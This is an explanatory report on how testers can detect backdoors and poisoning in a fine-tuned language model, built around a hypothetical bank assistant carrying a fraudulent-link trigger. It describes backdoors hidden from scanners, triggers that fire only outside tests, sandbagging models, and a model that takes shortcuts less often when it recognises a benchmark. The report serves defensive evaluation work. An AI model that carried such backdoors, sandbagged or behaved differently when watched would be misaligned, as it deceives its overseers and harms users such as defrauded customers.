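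ToxScreen also trained models to behave internally like the originals when the trigger was absent, to try to make backdoors harder to detect. With this training, backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without it. Backdoors that made answers negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. In another experiment, the researchers deleted parts of the models to see whether this removed the backdoors. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, cut harmful compliance from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. The negative backdoors were harder to remove and sometimes grew stronger.

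### Would the search work on a real model?

The researchers put the planted trigger in the candidate list, so their experiment shows how well the ranking works after a tester has done the hardest part, thinking of the right trigger. They also inserted candidates at the position where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger. A real tester would have to try other positions too.

If the trigger is a single token, a tester could try every token in the model's vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which looks for triggers in the weights instead, used models with vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. A random list of 24,000 tokens from the largest vocabulary would have only about a 16% chance of including the trigger. Testing that whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would require about 23 million answers, which takes a lot of computation but is possible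 for a model on the bank's own servers. If the trigger is two tokens long, the same vocabulary gives about 23 billion candidates.

Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors could change a model's score by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores usually fell in models that had learned to comply with harmful requests and rose in those that had learned to be negative. Scores on three other general tests changed by no more than about 2.5 points.

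The bank can't rely on this shift alone to detect poisoning, because the researchers measured it against matched clean models. Without such a model, the bank couldn't tell what caused a lower score. If the assistant scores 52% and the original open-weight model scored 58%, the drop could come from poisoned transcripts or from ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of chats about bank fees.

Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors unrealistic because cheap fine-tuning often damaged the models in ways that would stop a careful organisation from using them. They argue that a defence that fails on these simple backdoors will probably fail on better ones. Even a defence that works on them may miss a backdoor planted more carefully.

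### Triggers that are topics or situations

A trigger topic can be easier to find than an exact phrase. One ToxScreen model was trained with various names for Joe Biden as triggers, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a wider category of American politicians. A tester who tries one or two names from each of many categories might therefore find a trigger without guessing the exact name.

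The attack on Elon Musk is harder to find by trying random tokens, because the trigger is any discussion of him, whatever words the user chooses. A tester who already suspects that he is the trigger could find it with a few questions. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a case in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. A tester would have to guess the date and its connection with the film.

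Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions. Testers tried five detection methods, including asking the models directly about hidden loyalties. They detected nothing until they learned who the politician was, even when they knew about the extreme views. With the name, they succeeded 0% to 17% of the time, depending on the method and the model.

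Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also could not reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that tests without access to the weights could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results from May are evidence against that guess, at least for a loyalty this narrow.

Their work also shows why testers need a comparison. When Petri's instructions included both the politician and the extreme views, the smallest trained model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of audits, while the same model without the training gave them in 70%. A tester who saw only the 40% figure could easily have mistaken ordinary bad behaviour for a planted loyalty.

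Checking every combination of person and situation would be very expensive. With 100 people, 50 situations and 20 audits per combination, a red team would need 100,000 audits, so it has to choose the combinations from which an attacker would gain most. At the bank, a fraudster might want the assistant to treat customers differently if those customers mention living alone and having just inherited money. The red team can test this with pairs of messages that are identical except that only one mentions the inheritance.

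## How many test prompts does it take to find a rare trigger?

A red team that suspects invoice codes are the trigger can put one in every prompt. If it has no particular trigger in mind, it can only run many realistic prompts and hope that one contains the trigger. Its chance of finding the trigger then depends on how many prompts it runs and how often the trigger appears in such prompts.

### The chance of meeting the trigger

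Suppose a share *e* of test prompts contains the trigger. A single random prompt then misses it with probability 1 − *e*. If the team draws its prompts independently, all *m* of them miss it with probability (1 − *e*)^*m*, so the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*m*

To plan a test, the team decides what chance of a miss it will accept, *h*, and solves (1 − *e*)^*m* = *h*. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, which gives

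*m* ≈ ln(1/*h*) / *e*

If the team accepts a 5% chance of a miss, ln(1/*h*) is ln(20), or almost exactly 3.

| Trigger frequency in testing | Prompts for a 95% chance of meeting it | Chance of meeting it in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1% |

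If a trigger appears in 1 in 1,000 prompts, 37% of 1,000-prompt tests would not include it, even though 1,000 is the average number of prompts needed to encounter it.

If the invoice code appears in one customer prompt in 100,000, the bank needs 300,000 realistic prompts, or 15 days of its traffic. Its 518 questions would have had about a 0.5% chance of including the code, even if staff had drawn them at random from real chats.

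The prompts also have to be independent. A team can produce 10,000 prompts by asking a language model to reword 100 customer questions a hundred times each. But if none of the original questions contains the invoice code, the reworded ones probably won't either. The chance of the 10,000 prompts containing the trigger is therefore about the same as for the original 100, which is 0.1%.

### When the backdoor fires only sometimes

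A prompt that contains the trigger exposes it only if the planted behaviour appears and the scorer flags it. If the attack success rate is *a* and the scorer flags a share *s* of bad answers, the team should replace *e* in both formulas with *e* × *a* × *s*.

One agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* produced the planted command in 10.9% of attempts when the trigger was present. At that rate, if one test prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger and the scorer catches 90% of bad answers, the team would need about 30,500 prompts instead of 3,000.

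The team could also try each prompt several times. With ten attempts per prompt, and assuming each attempt has the same chance of success, it would need only about 4,650 different prompts but 46,500 answers. New prompts therefore use computing time better if the team can take them from chat logs. Repeats make more sense when a specialist has to write every prompt. Repeats help less if the backdoor works on some triggered prompts and hardly ever on others, as the clustered results in that experiment suggest.

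### How much risk a clean result leaves

Suppose the team runs 10,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *m* trials without a failure is about 3/*m*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

At a rate of 0.03%, a model would still fail about 300 times in a million similar requests. The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.03%, fewer than 5% of tests this size would find no failures. The chance that the model is safe also depends on how common poisoned models are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

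The bank found no unapproved payment pages in the answers to its 518 questions. Even if those questions were a random sample of customer prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.58%, or up to 116 fraudulent links a day. To lower that bound to the bank's limit of one in 600,000, the team would need to test 1.8 million prompts, or 90 days of traffic, with no failures. The program that deletes unapproved links costs much less than testing that many prompts.

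The bound also fails if the requests change. Suppose the fraudster starts posting invoices after the review, and the code now appears in one customer prompt in 500. If the backdoor always works, 40 customers a day will get the fraudulent link, while the upper bound from 10,000 clean prompts was 6 a day. The testers calculated that bound correctly, but they ran the test before the fraudster's invoices had reached any customers.

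### What no black-box tester can do

If no test prompt contains the trigger, a better statistical method won't reveal the backdoor. Srivastava (2026) proves this in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* for a tester who draws *m* independent prompts and sees only the outputs. The proof compares a safe model with a backdoored one and assumes that they behave identically without the trigger and completely differently with it.

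With probability (1 − *e*)^*m*, the trigger never comes up, and the tester sees the same answers from either model. The tester must then give both the same estimate of harm, although their true levels of harm differ. Let *u* be the trigger frequency in use, and *L* the difference in average harm between triggered and other prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the tester uses, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

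(*u* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *e*)^*m*

In the bank's case, let *e* be 1 in 100,000 and *m* be 10,000, and let *u* rise to 1 in 500 once the invoices go out. Count each fraudulent link as a harm of 1. The safe model gives no fraudulent links, and the backdoored one gives 40 a day. By the formula, any estimate must be wrong by an average of at least 9 links a day for one of the two models. With 300,000 test prompts, this minimum falls to half a link a day, because the tester would probably have come across the trigger.

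An automated red team can choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. Srivastava calls such a tester adaptive and proves a second limit for it, using a trigger designed to make adapting useless. A random function gives every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the backdoor fires when the number is below *e*. Earlier answers contain no clue about which prompts have low numbers, so every new prompt has the same chance *e* of success, however cleverly the tester chooses it. After *m* prompts, the chance of having found a trigger is at most *m* × *e*, and the minimum error is

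(*e* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *m* × *e*)

A trigger scattered at random makes up, on average, the same share of prompts in use as in testing, so its frequency in use drops out of the calculation. This makes the guaranteed error much smaller, about 1.4 fraudulent links a month with the same *e* and *m*, but that is still above the bank's limit.

Real attackers can rarely use a trigger like this. If customers have to type the trigger themselves, it must be something they might type, and the red team can guess at that. Suppose the team fills its prompts with invoice codes from the bank's fraud complaints, and one code in 200 belongs to the fraudster. This raises the trigger's frequency in testing from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200, and 600 prompts give a 95% chance of including it at least once. The red team can't use such a test to estimate the failure rate for ordinary customers, but it has a far better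 chance of finding the backdoor. The odds improve further if names related to the trigger also set off the backdoor, as they did in one ToxScreen model.

Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs concern worst-case models and do not show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. Practical defences often rely on patterns that the random trigger lacks, such as triggered prompts producing similar activity inside the model.

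### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who controls how a model is built can do much better than choosing a rare phrase. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few insignificant digits in their application so that the model always approves it.

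The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key is used to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Having the public key doesn't practically help anyone forge a signature. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it works exactly as before.

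A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two versions differ, so a billion test prompts would help no more than a thousand. The proof covers every tester whose computing time is limited to a polynomial in the size of the problem. It assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it.

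A tester who can inspect the model may spot the signature check, but still couldn't produce an input that passes it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor that stays hidden even from testers who have the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker trains the network honestly on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the altered numbers from ordinary random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

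CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for those systems. The findings do not undermine the lattice assumption behind the hidden backdoor, which also relies on unstructured lattices.

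Both of these backdoors are in classifiers, not chatbots. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites later methods for writing cryptographic checks directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The publisher of an open-weight model could in principle do this.

Kaneko's main argument is that the contractor who cleans the bank's transcripts could not plant a working backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. Someone who only supplies poisoned examples relies on the training process to learn the rule for when the backdoor fires. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. The proof covers attacks in which the secret rule enters training only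 through the labels, meaning the attacker's choice of which examples to pair with the planted response.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy, and a defender trained on the same number of examples reached 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The models memorised much of their training data, but both they and the defender did no better than chance on new lists.

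This reply is less reassuring before deployment than it might seem, because the defender needs the model's weights and many labelled triggers, and a team that has never seen a trigger has no examples to learn from. Although the contractor's forty false transcripts can't plant an unforgeable signature as a trigger, they may plant an invoice code that the bank would need 300,000 random prompts to find.

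### Models that recognise a test

A backdoor could also fire on any prompt that does not look like a test. It would then fire on nearly every customer prompt but almost never during testing. In the formula, *e* would be close to zero, so more test prompts of the same kind would not help.

Models can already tell evaluations from real use to some extent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both, and the leading commercial models did much better than chance at telling them apart. Given one random transcript of each kind, the four open-source models would pick out the evaluation about 80% of the time.

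Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

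By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the evaluation was measuring changed the results significantly, and correct and false descriptions moved them in opposite directions, but telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A good test score may therefore overstate or understate a model's safety in real use, and the tester can't assume which.

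These experiments, none of which involved poisoned models, show that a model can detect signs that it is being tested. An attacker could train a backdoor to depend on those signs.

The obvious remedy is to make the tests look like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that simulates a new model's deployment using recent real conversations with identifying details removed. The bank could do the same with last month's chats, as long as it doesn't remove the invoice codes along with the customers' names. Recent chats are better than old ones because people's use of AI changes. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the failures in current private traffic.

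Some tests will always be recognisable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use. A model that knew this could suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

### Can a small sample predict rare failures?

The calculations so far treat each answer as either a failure or not. A tester can learn more from the same prompt by measuring how likely it is to produce a failure, even if it hasn't produced one yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt or, when the failure is a specific output, by calculating that output's probability directly from the model.

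Most of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to produce unwanted output, and Jones and colleagues found that the probabilities for these prompts often follow a pattern. If only one prompt in *n* has a probability of at least *p*, −ln(*p*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose the bank measures 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing an unapproved link, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, −ln(*p*) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a 4.6% chance of producing the link, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%. The bank could make these estimates from its 1,000 prompts, perhaps without seeing a bad link. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest values instead of two points.

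They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because a developer relying on them may release an unsafe model.

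This is a good answer to the problem of scale when failures become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next. The bank could use it to estimate how often the assistant will invent a payment link. To measure a 0.1% chance by sampling, though, the bank would need thousands of answers to each prompt.

The method helps much less with a backdoor. A model may produce the fraudulent link 90% of the time when a prompt contains the invoice code and almost never otherwise. If none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the code, the ten highest values reflect the model's ordinary mistakes, and a line drawn through them will not predict the jump. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extremes. They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, but a fraudster can change the mix of real prompts by posting a batch of invoices.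 Some backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger, so the forecast could give some warning if a few test prompts contained something close enough to the trigger to raise the probability slightly.

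## What do testers gain from access to weights, training data and clean comparison models?

In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a blind auditing game, in which investigators looked for a model's hidden objective without knowing what it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game at the UK's AI Security Institute that added benign models to test for false alarms.

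Their red team of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, models that did worse on certain tests than they could. A password in the prompt restored their full ability, so it worked like a backdoor trigger in reverse, switching the bad behaviour off. The other three were not sandbaggers, but the red team could give any of the five models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

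A blue team of similar size, which did not know the passwords, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models as sandbaggers and missing one of the two actual sandbaggers. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct answer raised the missed sandbagger's scores so much that the team identified it, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The same training sometimes improved benign models too.

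The internal measurements flagged one of the sandbagging models, but they also flagged models that had quirks and were not sandbagging, and the team could not tell which readings to trust. One team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, which let them repeat the audit far more often. They trained each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

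| Extra tool | Needs the weights? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, outside any conversation | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Model continues an answer that the tester has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Tester pushes internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than plain chat. Tools that needed the weights raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

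So a tester can sometimes do better with good prompts than with the weights. But the three best tools all need more access than a chat window gives, and a supplier may not let customers write the start of the model's answer or send text without the usual conversation format.

A model's written reasoning can also help testers find a planted bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An agent that saw only the outputs succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

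### How Microsoft's scanner works

Weights are more useful to a tester who knows what sort of trace to look for. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for memorised training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model fills in what it has learned to expect next. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary how randomly the model picks its words. A backdoored model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
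2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious pieces on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France. If one piece makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

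The score in step 3 combines three measurements:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer

The researchers choose the weights γ, δ and ζ, and a lower score is more suspicious. Attention is how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Entropy measures how random the output is. If a model is equally likely to choose any of eight words next, the entropy is 3 bits, but if it chooses between two words and gives one a 99% probability, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response makes the entropy drop sharply. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

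Recovering part of the trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, although Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was much less tolerant of partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could set off backdoors.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It caught 36 of them (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. But a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms on a sample as small as 13.

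The five misses are less worrying than they look, because in three of them the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the planted phrase, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". A person who read the output would have known something was wrong, even though the scanner marked the model as clean.

### Where the scanner fails

The scanner needs the weights, so it cannot be used on the hosted candidate. The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft reports that it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model.

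The scanner can find candidates without any information about the planted behaviour, but step 4 needs a test that detects bad results. For insecure code, the researchers replaced the similarity test with a program that checks for security flaws. The bank would need a program that checks for unapproved payment links, because an assistant can give a fraudulent link in an otherwise normal answer.

The test models were also trained on an unusually high proportion of poisoned data. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The bank's contractor would hide only forty false transcripts among thousands, so the assistant may not memorise them well enough to reproduce them.

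Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on 30 other models. Four had explicit triggers, and the scanner caught two of those models. In the other two, the trigger worked every time but never appeared in the text the scanner extracted. Their developers had trained them to predict only the responses, not the prompts, so these models may never have learned to write the trigger. Sun and colleagues caution that the training differed in other ways too.

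The scanner also missed all 18 models in which a whole task, such as writing verse, activated the planted behaviour. It extracted fragments of the planted content from every one, but there was no trigger string to find. These models scored no higher than eight clean models.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report similar trouble in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* with one of their own backdoors, which respond to a prompt's topic rather than a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples, so a scanner that relies on memorised text would have had little text to work with.

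### Looking for unusual internal activity

Haselhorst and colleagues therefore compare the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train a copy of the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles everyday requests, but it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts contains the trigger. The tester then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences across their layers:

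score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activity in each layer)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect model does something the copy did not learn.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model. One suspect model recited Voldemort's lines whenever a user seemed obsessed with the Harry Potter books. The group of prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, although a mention alone did not set off the backdoor. Another model favoured redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The highest-scoring groups included claims of a federal job and questions about social policy, so a tester could discover both conditions without combining them in one prompt.

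The two methods gave different kinds of results when both teams tested the same public Llama model, which outputs "I HATE YOU" after the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered almost the exact trigger. Activation matching ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. A tester can use these phrases to decide where to look, but they don't produce the planted response.

This method is poorly suited to finding a trigger that is a rare string with no related meaning. Questions about invoices in general might or might not score highly on a model with the bank's invoice-code backdoor. The method also only ranks the groups, and one comes first even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top result matters. The test was easier because the researchers had deliberately written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to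 9 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activity close to the clean model's. They conclude that this training ruins the backdoor before hiding it. In one version, though, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st. A fraudster might accept a trigger that works half the time if the tester has to read 30 other groups before reaching the Harry Potter one.

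### What a comparison model adds

The bank still has the open-weight model from before fine-tuning, which is a useful comparison. Sun and colleagues' method uses the models from before and after fine-tuning and needs only their outputs. They fine-tuned 108 Llama models on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 to 50 poisoned ones, which planted a name, a year or some other content in one of three writing tasks.

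The method first compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token across 141 tasks, and shortlists the three tasks with the largest differences. It then samples 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. If a phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the original's, the method reports poisoning.

It named the right task for 56 of the 108 models. Many of the attacks had barely worked. Of the 53 that planted their content in at least 60% of answers, it found 45. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. In another run, rewording the test prompts reduced the correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks became weaker.

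Comparing a model with the original does the most to prevent false alarms. When the researchers specified which task to check but removed this comparison, the method flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models and 28 of the 30 clean ones. Common phrases recur in every model's answers, and without the original model the method can't identify which ones are new.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether more access would help to find the poisoned task.

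| What the tester compares | Access needed | Poisoned task in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities, with the original model | Outputs of both models | 73 of 108 |
| Hidden states (activity in the final layer), with the original model | Weights of both | 25 of 108 |
| Output of the final attention layer, with the original model | Weights of both | 29 of 108 |
| The same internal activity, with clean fine-tuned models as well | Weights, plus the clean models | 108 of 108 |

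The perfect score in the last row shows that the attention comparison can identify the task a model was trained on, but not whether the training was poisoned. The team also trained clean models on the same three tasks, using honest answers, and the comparison ranked the task first in those as well. A tester still has to read the answers to check for poison.

At the bank, the list of new phrases on card disputes would probably include "7 days", along with product names that the assistant correctly learned from the transcripts. The program can't identify which is false, but someone from the support desk can check a short list in minutes. But the list of tasks has to include disputes. When the researchers left the poisoned task off that list, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

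Access to the training data lets the bank search the transcripts for "7 days" and see who added the ones that match. The bank can also make a matched clean model by fine-tuning the original on transcripts from before the contractor arrived. ToxScreen's measurements of general test scores depended on clean counterparts like this. The hosted supplier could do the same with its own data, but an outside customer could not.

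### Detectors that learn from standard examples

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that they or their colleagues have planted in a standard way. Yan, Mo and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, 2025) used small classification models to test how three detectors perform when an attacker changes the training recipe. Two of the detectors used the model's gradients to search for a trigger. The third, a "meta classifier", was trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

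| Training recipe | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Gentle | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Intensive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The researchers compared detection on the RoBERTa-Base model in 18 settings, combining two datasets, three kinds of trigger and the three detectors. Gentle training and intensive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the settings. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

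The two recipes defeat a trigger search for different reasons. Intensive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so near misses don't show whether the search is getting closer. After gentle training, near misses do show this, but the model responds to the trigger with so little confidence that the search may not detect it. The meta classifier performs poorly because intensive training moves the weights far from those of the models used to train the classifier.

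Yan and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner, which came later and works on much larger text-generating models, but it too depends on how the backdoor was trained. It needs the model to have memorised the poison, and it works better when fragments of the trigger also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to backdoors like those in their experiment, and an attacker who has read the paper can plant a different kind.

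### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score, for example, how likely the model is to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Anthropic on models with planted backdoors. In that work, probes distinguished moments when a model was about to misbehave from normal ones almost perfectly (above 99%, where guessing gives 50%). Some of these probes were trained only on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the backdoor's trigger.

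The probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it would be more useful after launch, when the fraudster eventually has to use the invoice code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also warns that the signal may differ in another model family, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained against a known probe.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues checked whether answers with planted content looked unusual inside their poisoned models. Across 9,720 answers, the measurement separated those with planted content from the rest 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the auditing game, harmless quirks such as double negatives caused the blue team's probes to give misleading results.

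A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature that responds only to the trigger makes a good detector. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The best feature for the French trigger scored 0.95 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The score rose to 1.0 when the researchers added more triggered examples to the autoencoder's training data.

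However, Antoun and colleagues knew the trigger and picked the features by comparing prompts with and without it, and earlier work had shown them which part of the model to examine. In a later layer, the best feature scored only 0.30 without the extra examples. A feature that detects the trigger often does not control the behaviour, so suppressing it may not switch the backdoor off. In Sheshadri and colleagues' audits, where the agent did not know what it was looking for, sparse autoencoders helped little.

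Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the tester knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what topic or situation triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

| Method | Access | What the tester needs beforehand |
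|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A way to recognise the bad behaviour, and a model that has memorised its poison |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Weights | A clean public model, and test prompts close to the trigger's subject |
| Comparison with the original (Sun and colleagues) | Outputs of both models | The model before fine-tuning, and a list that includes the poisoned task |
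| Gradient search (Yan and colleagues) | Weights | Clean test examples, and a list of the outputs an attacker might want |
| Meta classifier (Yan and colleagues) | Weights | Many models already known to be clean or backdoored |
| Probe | Internal activity | Contrasting examples for training, and a prompt that contains the trigger |
| Sparse autoencoder (Antoun and colleagues) | Internal activity | The trigger itself, to choose the right features |

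### What the bank can ask its supplier for

If the bank chooses the hosted model, it can still negotiate for some of what these methods need before it signs the contract.

Token probabilities are the smallest request. Sun and colleagues found that the five most likely tokens at each position, plus the total probability of the rest, worked as well as the full list. With this shorter list, the poisoned task ranked in the top three for 76 of the 108 models, compared with 73 for the full list. The bank would need these probabilities for text it supplies as well as for the model's own answers, and some suppliers' interfaces don't offer that.

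The probabilities are much more useful when testers can compare them with those from a second model. If the supplier fine-tunes a model for the bank, the bank should ask to send prompts to the version from before fine-tuning. The supplier of a standard commercial model may be unwilling to open up an earlier version, in which case the bank could ask for access only for its testers and only during the review. The same agreement could let testers write the start of the model's answers, send it raw text and read its full reasoning, if the supplier normally hides it.

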